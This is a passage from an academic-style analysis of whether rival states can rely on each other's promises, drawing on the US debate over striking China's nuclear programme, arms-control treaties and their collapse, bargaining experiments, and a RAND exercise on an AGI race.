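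In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, sent the defence secretary a list of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. The options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on China's weapons plants, according to documents in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). The chiefs saw no guarantee that even open force would work. The State Department later asked for a plan to bomb the plants with conventional weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the reply came on 14 December, three weeks after Kennedy's assassination.

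Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the best case against an attack. In October 1963 he argued that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious and would not change the balance of power in East Asia. In April 1964 he reviewed the possible methods of attack. Bombing would take too many flights, the United States had no agents in China who could carry out an attack, and Taiwan's air force was too weak. A team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not destroy it.

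Johnson thought a successful attack would have one large benefit, which was that India, and perhaps Japan, would have less reason to build a bomb. But the United States might not know where all the plants were. Even a successful attack would delay China by only four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would blame the United States. He concluded that the Chinese threat did not justify these risks.

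Johnson weighed much the same factors as Burdette and Demelash do for AI, but he could not estimate the size of the shift in power from capabilities alone. Kennedy and Johnson worried about the same small number of future Chinese bombs, but Kennedy expected China to become more aggressive once it had them, while Johnson expected it to take few risks.

On 15 September 1964 the new president, Lyndon Johnson, accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test a nuclear bomb than to attack it without provocation. They left open the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. An election was weeks away, and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

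American intelligence judged China's capabilities no better than its intentions. Analysts assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, so they watched for a reactor, and in August 1964 they estimated that China would not test a bomb until after the end of the year. But China's uranium plant at Lanzhou had been producing material good enough for a bomb since January. On 15 October the CIA's scientists revised the estimate and expected a test within the next six to eight months. China tested the bomb the next day, and the debris showed that it had used uranium. This is a problem for the realist advice to judge rivals by their capabilities, at least where the capability is new and secret.

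Robert Johnson's forecast of China's conduct has held up better, though not perfectly. On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has never used one. But in 1969 Chinese troops fought Soviet border guards, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear sites. Five years earlier, the Soviet ambassador had told the Americans that a Chinese bomb was of no importance to his country.

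American intentions had also changed, in China's favour. Any Chinese officials who had learned in the summer of 1963 how Kennedy talked about their nuclear plants could reasonably have expected an attack. Little more than a year later, Lyndon Johnson, who had become president because Kennedy was assassinated, had decided against one.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that such attacks were much more likely between states with a history of violent conflict. The coefficient for that history in their statistical model was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and a later reproduction confirmed this result. An association that strong is unlikely to be due to chance, though it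 rests on a small number of attacks.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way. Britain and its allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway several times, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes up to 2012: Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

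States have considered attacks and decided against them at least as often. Fuhrmann describes Egyptian plans against Israel in 1967, a Soviet proposal to the United States in the 1970s for an attack on South Africa, and the American debate over North Korea in 1994. In the 1980s, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute.

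This record is evidence against the view that the mere possibility of betrayal decides what states do. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although the two countries were not friendly and Algeria may have wanted a bomb, partly because they had never fought a major war. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have attacked British plants in the early 1950s. Every state without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies considered building a bomb or built one. Governments evidently form views about how a rival will behave and act on them. Those views may be wrong, and a state that attacks only old enemies may overlook a new one.

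It is less clear whether the costs of an attack hold states back. In an earlier version of their study, from 2009, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted substantial costs if a threat seemed large enough. But in Fuhrmann's own account of particular decisions, those costs played a part. Indian officials feared condemnation, and in 2007 President George W. Bush refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected a severe political reaction, although he thought the mission would be easy. Such costs may matter only when leaders are undecided, and a statistical study of a few dozen cases might not detect that effect.

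The finding about retaliation comes from targets that had no nuclear weapons. It is weak evidence about retaliation for an attack on AI data centres in the United States or China, because either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The closest precedents are the American calls for war against the Soviet Union in the 1950s and the Soviet plans against China in 1969, and neither state attacked.

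In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than newspapers suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. The two countries fired missiles at each other in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The order of events fits their theory, since open violence came before the attack on the nuclear programme. But anyone who relied in 2012 on the absence of a direct war would have been wrong by 2025. Relying on the two countries' relations in 1977 would have been a larger mistake. Israel was then proposing to Iran's government that they attack Iraq's nuclear plants together, and a revolution removed that government within two years.

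## The institutionalist reply and the record of arms-control treaties

Institutionalists reply to realists by asking how soon B would notice if A began to behave differently, and how much A would lose by doing so. This reply does not depend on knowing what A will want, so institutionalists can accept that no treaty could have helped Israel in 1977 foresee Iran's revolution.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane started from the realist premise that states are self-interested and live under anarchy, and argued that they still have good reason to set up common rules. Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, sums up the benefits Keohane had in mind: states come to expect cooperation, spend less on negotiating each new deal, and know more about who is keeping to the rules. Jervis (2001) leaves room for a similar answer in *Was the Cold War a Security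 Dilemma?*, since he thought states can sometimes adopt safeguards against exploitation if a peaceful rival turns aggressive.

### How rules might restrain a changed government

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, applied the point about information to security. They replied to realists that a state that always assumes the worst accepts worse average results to avoid a terrible one, and that better information would let it do this less often.

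Suppose A and B agree to cap the number of chips in their largest data centres and let inspectors count them. If a new government in A wants to dominate B and needs more chips to do it, it must first exceed the cap. The inspectors report the extra chips, and B learns that something has changed without knowing what A's leaders were thinking. Inspection works after any change of intentions, as long as the new government has to do something visible before it can do harm. It fails if A already has everything it needs within the cap, because the inspectors will then report full compliance until A attacks.

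By cheating, A also risks losing the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose cooperating with B is worth 1 unit a year to A, A values each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's, and B will stop cooperating for good if it catches A cheating. A then stands to lose 9 units, so it will cheat only for a larger gain. If the two governments link the AI agreement to a trade deal worth another unit a year, A stands to lose 18.

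New leaders in A who dislike B may still want the trade. But leaders who expect to lose office soon may value next year only 0.7 times as much as this year, and for them the two agreements together are worth less than 5. Repeated dealings can therefore restrain a somewhat more aggressive government, but not one that wants domination more than everything it would give up. This restraint also depends on later rounds in which B can punish A, as Fearon's gunslinger example shows.

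There is some evidence that a state's bad conduct in one area does hurt it in others. Schmidt, using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the treaty's other members ratify fewer agreements with that state. Keohane and Martin give an example of linkage from the Falklands War of 1982, when the European Community's members tied their sanctions against Argentina to a dispute over budget contributions. Britain would have found it much harder to maintain the sanctions without an organisation in which its partners were already bargaining over something else.

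An agreement can also give people inside a country a reason to defend it. Keohane and Martin do not develop this idea, but they describe how the European Court of Justice extended its influence with the help of networks of lawyers and judges, until European law reached deep into member states' national law. A minister who wants to ignore that law has to defy judges at home. Companies in A that earn a lot from B's market might likewise oppose any breach that would close it. Such groups usually outlast a particular leader, though an aggressive successor might weaken them before breaking the agreement.

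Physical equipment can be harder to change than politics. Keohane and Martin cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution, which found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. New rules about which tanks ships may use sharply reduced the oil that crews deliberately discharged at sea. A captain cannot replace the tanks mid-voyage, even if he changes his mind about complying.

### Power and high stakes

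Keohane and Martin were answering Mearsheimer, who had argued in 1994 that institutions "largely mirror the distribution of power" because the strongest states write the rules to suit themselves. He accepted that the superpowers had signed arms-control agreements during the Cold War, but thought this was possible because the deals roughly matched each side's strength and dealt with the fear of cheating. By this reasoning, A would keep to a limit on AI only as long as the limit matched its strength, and might drop it after pulling ahead. Mearsheimer also thought that institutions help least in military affairs, where cheating is most dangerous.

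There is evidence for both points. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 times since 1945 that the United States, the most powerful state of the period, withdrew support from an international agreement or organisation. In a random sample of agreements, Barbara Koremenos found formal provisions for punishment in almost half of those on economics and human rights, but in far fewer of those on security.

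Keohane and Martin replied that institutions combine with power to affect what states do, and that they had never claimed more. They argued that rational governments would not spend so much on institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat. Keohane and Martin pointed out that five years later it was preparing to admit new members, and it has since grown to 32 members.

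This is a good answer to the claim that institutions have no effect, but it is less relevant to rivals. NATO's members are allies, and European governments did not risk conquest by obeying a court. Keohane and Martin conceded that institutions would not matter in a world of only two states whose interests conflicted completely. A and B would both lose from an accident or a war, but their interests would come closer to complete conflict if AI offered one of them a decisive strategic advantage. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma in which both sides would gladly give up expansion in return for safety, but clearing up a misunderstanding would not help them because technology, or fear of the other's growing power, puts safety out of reach.

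Mearsheimer's point about high stakes weakens the hope that an agreement will bind A more than it weakens the hope that the agreement will warn B. Even if A breaks a treaty when the temptation is greatest, the treaty may still have been worth signing if B saw the breach coming and had time to prepare.

### Agreements made to end

People who negotiate treaties expect circumstances to change. In the working paper from 2009, Koremenos had trained coders judge which problems each of 145 agreements from the random sample was meant to solve. They found uncertainty about the state of the world in 66% of the agreements. For example, when Denmark and Sweden agreed in 1974 to clean up the strait between them, neither knew how much pollution the water could absorb. The coders found uncertainty about the parties' preferences, the problem closest to B's doubts about A, in only 10%. Koremenos calls uncertainty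 about preferences perhaps the greatest strategic obstacle to cooperation. States may seldom need agreements to address it, or they may try to reach such agreements and fail. The sample cannot show which, because it includes only signed agreements.

The coders found a commitment problem in 18% of the agreements. One of these was a 1973 investment treaty between Mauritius and France. They judged that Mauritius wanted to bind later governments that might be tempted to seize foreign property. Some governments, then, use treaties to reassure others about what their successors will do.

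Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* reports that the typical agreement lasts for a fixed term, as do more than 80% of economic ones, even though a promise without an end date might seem the most credible. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) argues that states use fixed terms when they are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains, so that they can renegotiate once they know more. Members of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 did so, revising their export quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a fixed term as insurance and finds that states use it more when they face greater uncertainty.

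A fixed term shortens the period over which B has to guess A's intentions. At the 3% yearly rate used earlier, a restrained A has a 14% chance of turning aggressive during a five-year agreement, compared with 46% over 20 years. Before each renewal, B can reassess A and decide whether to promise anything more. But a short term also lets A prepare for the day the limit ends.

Most agreements also allow members to leave early. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. At least one state had left 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%. For treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, the figure was 14%, so the risk that some member will leave seems to build up over decades. These figures count withdrawal from an obsolete labour convention the same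 as withdrawal from an arms treaty, and they leave out states that cheat without withdrawing, so they don't measure how often states betray their partners.

Helfer describes a dilemma that resembles B's. If leaving is easy, more states will join and they may promise more, but each will hesitate to invest in an agreement that its partners may quit at short notice. If leaving is hard, fewer will sign, and those that later want to get out may break the rules instead. Negotiators often settle on a period of notice before withdrawal. The other parties then learn that a state has changed its mind, which it would conceal if it cheated.

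A long enough delay before withdrawal can outlast the government that wants to leave. The Paris Agreement on climate change let no country leave in its first three years and then required a year's notice. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election (Huikuri 2023). Joe Biden won, and the United States rejoined after 107 days. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired by then, so he had to wait only one year.

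Arms-control treaties usually require a withdrawing state to give reasons as well as notice. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a party could leave if it decided that extraordinary events "have jeopardized its supreme interests". Helfer notes that such clauses let the withdrawing state judge whether its reasons are good enough. A determined government can also ignore the notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest in 1993.

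### The danger of letting inspectors in

If monitoring can protect B against a change in A, we would expect rivals to sign many more arms-control agreements than they do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its total output. When both rivals arm, their relative strength often stays about the same, so both would be better off agreeing to spend less.

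The usual explanation for why arms-control treaties are rare is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this insufficient, because a state can open its bases and factories to inspectors. They argue that if inspectors would catch any cheating at once, it would not matter whether either side had aggressive aims. This is the strongest form of the institutionalist reply, and it covers future aims as well as present ones.

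Their model shows how good the inspectors have to be. Suppose A has promised B not to build a weapon. Each round of secret work costs A an amount k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, B detects the attempt with probability τ. Success would leave A better off by G than being caught and punished would. The deal saves the two sides S by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most that B can offer A for complying and take away if it cheats. With δ again standing for the value of the next round relative to this one, A keeps its promise if

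δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what A can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. B has to watch more closely if A could build the weapon faster. Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If A's secret work has a 10% chance of succeeding in each round, B needs a 16% chance of detecting a failed attempt, and this rises to 78% if A's chance of success is 30%.

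But close inspection is dangerous for A. Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn where its entrances are and how well it is guarded. If B learns enough, it may do better by attacking A than by keeping the agreement. A deal must therefore allow enough inspection to satisfy B without making A unsafe, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. If B needs a 78% chance of detecting a violation, but inspections that gave it more than a 60% chance would tempt it to attack, the two sides can't reach a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

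Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that hid the weapons programmes also organised Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States went to war in 2003.

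Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily count them. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections to reassure each country that the others were complying. Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of its navy ministry worried that if they revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", France might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

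In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed on limits in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 covered mobile missiles, which satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself, and the negotiators settled on narrower ones. At a permitted factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

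The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off arose in some very large rivalries. This does not show that the trade-off caused that share of arming, and Coe and Vaynman chose their cases instead of counting every failed negotiation. The documents they cite are more persuasive than the percentage, because officials on several sides wrote down this fear.

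The trade-off also gives A a version of B's problem. Even if B's present government uses what the inspectors learn only to check compliance, a later one could use it to choose targets, and A cannot take the information back. The problem is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, which is why Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology in order to control its military ones, which would be a serious difficulty for any limit on AI.

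### Four agreements that ended

*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, credits New START and the INF Treaty with making East-West competition more stable and predictable. Both have now ended, as have the ABM Treaty and Iran's nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers.

| Agreement | In force | Formal notice | Earlier public warning |
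|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, on missile defences | 1972–2002 | 6 months, from the United States | July 1999: US law favouring a national missile defence |
| INF Treaty, on ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 1988–2019 | 6 months, from the United States | July 2014: US accusation that Russia was cheating |
| Iran nuclear agreement | From 2016; the United States left in 2018 | None, but US sanctions took 3 to 6 months to return | March 2015: open letter from 47 US senators |
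| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | None needed, as the treaty had an end date | February 2023: Russia's suspension of inspections |

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that neither superpower could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, argues that the treaty's supporters made it serve disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. This may help explain how it outlasted six American presidents with very different aims. Satellite monitoring also worked. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

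While the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted, neither side built a nationwide defence, though doubts that one would work also held them back. George W. Bush, the seventh president to serve under the treaty, gave notice of withdrawal because he wanted a defence against small arsenals such as North Korea's, which had hardly been a concern in 1972. The first interceptors for this defence went into their silos in Alaska in July 2004, 31 months later. That gave Russia time to respond, though it did not need to hurry because a few dozen interceptors could not stop its thousands of warheads.

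The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, so a government that wanted such weapons again would have to build new ones. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China do not want stability as Americans understand it, and that such opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible. The INF Treaty counts against the second claim, because Soviet and American aims were also opposed.

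By 2007 Russia's leaders were complaining that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty barred Russia from having missiles that other countries had. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to detect Russia's new cruise missile without them. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing the missile in the late 2000s, firing it over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed both kinds of test. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation several years later and left the treaty five years after that, by which time Russia had deployed the missile.

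The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of its own 16 days after the treaty ended. It could do this so soon because the treaty had never covered ship-launched missiles, and the United States adapted one its navy already used. Six months' notice of withdrawal offers little protection if a state can legally bring a banned weapon that close to completion.

The Iran agreement did more to slow a capability than the other three. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. A state's breakout time is how long it needs to gain a dangerous capability after abandoning a limit. For Iran, that capability was enough uranium for one bomb, and American officials estimated that these steps lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

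The United States was the party that changed its mind about the nuclear agreement with Iran. Barack Obama had made the agreement without asking the Senate to ratify it, and the senators' letter warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. European allies' objections did not stop him, nor did the harm to Boeing, which lost the sale of 80 airliners. Inspections in Iran showed Washington what Iran was doing, but they could not resolve Tehran's uncertainty about what an American president would do.

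Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step. Inspectors reported the main steps, so other governments had ample warning, but they could not agree on an effective response. By early 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Within weeks of the Israeli and American bombing in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, as a state might if it feared that openness helped its attackers. Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to bring back United Nations sanctions that September, a move Russia and China could not veto. On 18 October 2025 Iran declared that the agreement's restrictions no longer applied.

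New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Relations collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the inspections and data exchanges, but promised to respect the limits. In early 2025, without inspectors, the American government could report only that Russia "may have" slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of the previous year.

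New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit replaced it. Both countries have hundreds of spare warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers, so even under the treaty neither was far from being able to deploy a larger force. The treaty's end was less dangerous than this suggests, because the extra warheads would not enable either country to destroy all of the other's submarines at sea.

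### How much warning is enough

In all four cases, other governments had public warning years before the agreement ended. How much the warning was worth depended on what they could do with it. If L is A's breakout time, D is how long B takes to notice a breach, and R is how long B needs to agree on a response and carry it out, B is safe if

L − D > R

This condition does not depend on what A wants. It addresses the realist premise that B may be too weak to protect itself by the time A's intentions change, but not the premise that B cannot foresee the change. Under the Iran agreement, breakout time (L) was about a year, and detection time (D) was probably a few weeks at most at the plants that inspectors visited regularly. That left most of a year for a response (R). With the Russian cruise missile, detection alone took several years. The response to Iran after 2019 shows that response time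 also includes the time governments spend disagreeing.

Coe and Vaynman reach a result more favorable to deals. They find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would be worth making even if A could arm quickly and B could respond only slowly. B would see the breach at once and respond just as slowly as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave B no worse off.

This assumes that B gives up nothing by signing. In the opening example, B slowed its AI programme because it relied on A's promise, and every year of that reliance may have added to R. Having held back, B needs a warning period longer than the time it would take to catch up or find another defence. B can shorten that time by keeping its engineers, chips and plans ready for a restart, but A may then suspect B of preparing to break the agreement.

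## Experiments, surveys and policy exercises

Historical records seldom show why a government trusted or attacked a rival, because power, fear and domestic politics tend to change together. Experimenters can change one factor at a time. They can tell two players how far power will shift, or make promises binding for one group and unenforceable for another. The players are usually students competing for a few dollars, so the results are better evidence of how people reason about promises than of what a nuclear power would risk.

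### Fighting now to avoid a weaker future

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), ran a laboratory version of Fearon's bargaining model. Pairs of students divided a resource worth $1 in each round. Player A proposed a split, and player B accepted or rejected it. If B rejected it, both players paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. B had a 70% chance of winning this lottery in the first round but only 30% from the second round on, and both players knew these odds from the start.

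The two groups, of 36 students each, differed only in how long their games were likely to last. After each round, the computer continued the game with 70% probability in one group and 30% in the other. B could therefore expect to spend another 2.3 rounds in the weaker position in the longer game, but only 0.4 in the shorter one. In the longer game, fighting at once is worth $2.13 to B on average, while peace is worth only $1.56 even if A gives up the whole first dollar. In the shorter game, fighting is worth $0.80 and peace up to $1.07, so A can offer B enough to prevent a fight.

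In theory, B should always fight in the longer game and never in the shorter one. Among students who had already played many games, B rejected the first offer 63% of the time in the longer game and 51% in the shorter one, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced students showed no difference. The results fell short of the theory partly because A often offered too little in the shorter game, averaging 63 cents when B should have held out for 73. When experienced players in B's position were offered at least 70 cents, they rejected 61% of offers in the longer game and 35% in the shorter one, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

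*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) also found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict between players. When power was about to shift, giving players private information as well made no significant difference. The border dispute between A and B also involves a coming shift in power.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested more possible solutions to the problem with 470 students in Nanjing. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. Player A made the offers, and only player B could start a fight, so B never had to fear an attack. A fight in either stage decided who got all 20 tokens, and each player lost 5 tokens by fighting. B's chance of winning was 80% in the first stage and 30% in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens to B on average, one more than A could offer before B's chance of winning fell.

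| What the players faced | Does theory predict a fight? | Games with a fight in the first stage |
|---|---|---:|
| The basic game | Yes | 56.6% |
| B starts with a 70% chance of winning | No | 41.0% |
| A's second offer is binding from the start | No | 44.3% |
| The same pair plays 20 games | Yes | 37.4% |
| The players chat for two minutes first | Yes | 28.9% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | Yes | 71.8% |
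| Fighting costs 9 tokens | No | 26.8% |

Reducing B's initial advantage made fights less common, as the theory predicts, but by only about 16 percentage points. Many players fought even when A could offer enough to satisfy them. When A offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, B still fought 25% of the time in this version, compared with 47% in the basic game. Some players may have cared about fairness or wanted to punish a previous partner's meanness, motives that a model of rational states leaves out.

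The cost of fighting made more difference. When a fight cost 9 tokens and A offered all 10 in the first stage, B fought less than 8% of the time. This supports Fearon's view that the danger of nuclear retaliation makes preventive war over AI unlikely. A cyberattack from which leaders expect to lose little is closer to the version in which a fight cost 1 token. In that version, B fought in most games whatever A offered.

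The sums at stake in Nanjing were tiny, with 5 tokens worth about 15 US cents. Experimenters can reply that the bargaining models depend on the relative sizes of the payoffs, so the same logic should apply to much larger stakes. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the results but a weaker one of the percentages, because a student who gambles 15 cents out of irritation might behave quite differently if a country were at stake.

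### Promises, contracts and conversation

In the basic game, A also announced in the first stage what it planned to offer in the second, and both players knew that A could change its mind. This announcement is the closest these experiments come to the promise in the opening example. Abbink and colleagues found that the size of the promised share had no detectable effect on whether B fought. In the second stage, A offered an average of less than half a token out of 10, though by then many players in A's position had already given B most of the first 10.

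Making the plan binding reduced fights from 57% to 44% of games. Fights continued partly because A often made a poor offer. In 42% of cases the binding total was below the 11 tokens that B could expect from fighting, and B then fought 60% of the time. When the total was high enough, B still fought 32% of the time. A treaty that no future government could break might likewise fail if its terms gave one side too little.

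The ability to bind itself did not raise A's average earnings, which stayed at about 3.6 tokens. B's rose from 10.2 to 11.8 because A sometimes offered more than it needed to. If governments expect the same result, a leading state may hesitate to bind itself even when it can.

Fights were less common with chat than with binding offers, even though chat did not commit A to anything. After chatting, many pairs settled on an equal division, in which A gave B either all 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. The second arrangement required trust, since A could keep everything once B was weak. When A opened with an offer of 5 tokens, B fought 66% of the time without a chat and 31% of the time with one. Yet A's formal announcement of its second offer still had no effect. The students may have learned something from how their partners talked that they could not learn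 from a number on a screen.

These players had to trust each other for only a few minutes, and the person who made the promise was also the one tempted to break it. Talks between the United States and China may help their present leaders in a similar way, but would do less to reassure either side about officials who have not yet taken part.

Playing repeatedly with the same partner also reduced fights, which seems to contradict Tingley's finding that a longer future makes conflict more common. The results differ because every new game in Nanjing restored B's 80% chance of winning, so a player who treated B badly in one game faced a strong and resentful B in the next. In Tingley's experiment, B stayed weak once power had shifted, and a longer game meant living with the consequences for longer. A decisive strategic advantage in AI would be much more like Tingley's experiment.

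### Recognising a restrained player

In the bargaining experiments, B had no reason to wonder what A wanted. Yoder and Haynes made uncertainty about the other side's aims the main difficulty in their test of Kydd's model, which had 321 participants at Purdue University in Indiana, nearly all of them undergraduates. A computer gave each player the payoffs of either a restrained or an aggressive state. Players knew only the chance that their partner was restrained, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each player then chose twice whether to cooperate. The first choice was worth between a fifth and twice as much as the second, in which a player could earn up to $1. Between the choices, players guessed their partner's type and received 50 cents if they were right.

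Cooperation in the first round was a stronger sign that a player was restrained when the stakes in that round were higher. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated were restrained when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. But restrained players were also less willing to risk cooperating at the higher stakes. Pairs of restrained players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round's stakes were between these extremes, as Kydd's model predicts.

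The model predicts that every restrained pair will cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but the highest rate Yoder and Haynes observed was 54%, with high initial trust and two rounds of equal value. With low initial trust, between 60% and 80% of restrained pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. This counts against Kydd's claim that restrained states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first.

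Suspicion sometimes lowered players' own earnings. In situations where a restrained player would have earned more by cooperating in the first round, players defected 43% of the time. In one of these situations, players who cooperated earned an average of 91 cents over the game, while those who defected earned 65 cents. Players who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated.

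Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people tend to assume the worst, and that anarchy does not force everyone to do so. If they are right, realism describes certain leaders better than it describes the situation all leaders face. The passage of time is then a problem for the side receiving a promise as well as the side making it. A signal from A that satisfies B's present government might not satisfy the next one, even if A has not changed.

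### What the public makes of a costly signal

In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults to judge the four kinds of costly signal described earlier. Each respondent read that Country X was threatening Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text gave the cost of the signal as 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Respondents then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

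| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only with reducible costs, which X could recover by keeping its word. The other three kinds had no such effect, perhaps because a half-hearted signal suggests weak resolve. A high cost made the threat more believable with sunk costs, tied hands and reducible costs. With installment costs, the increase was too small to rule out chance, which is discouraging for reassurance because these payments are meant to continue for years.

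Comparisons down the columns are less reliable than those along the rows. All four threats in the first column cost nothing, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone must have affected the ratings considerably.

The results for reducible costs look promising for a state that leaves a refundable deposit with a third country. But the survey suggests that a deposit much smaller than the gain from domination may convince people, even though such a deposit would not restrain an aggressive government in Patell and Guest's model.

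Ratings of threats may also not apply to promises of restraint. X had to act aggressively to keep its word, and the public could expect to learn fairly soon whether it would. Nobody asked these respondents whether X would still intend to keep its word after ten years and two changes of government. Researchers could ask this cheaply in a survey by describing the same promise with different dates or a new leader in office, although the answers would show how credible the public found the promise, not how likely the new leader was to keep it.

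Researchers disagree about how closely such samples resemble the people who would make these decisions. Quek cites an earlier study in which members of an elite responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. Yoder and Haynes cite another in which military officers gathered less information than students and were less willing to do nothing. If B's advisers had those habits, B might act against A on less evidence than the Purdue students had.

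### Advising a president about AGI

Policy exercises use more suitable participants and a more realistic setting, but researchers have less control over them. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions that RAND ran with a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants played advisers to the US president in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. American intelligence first told them that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company reported passing a performance threshold that it considered to be AGI and asked for government support.

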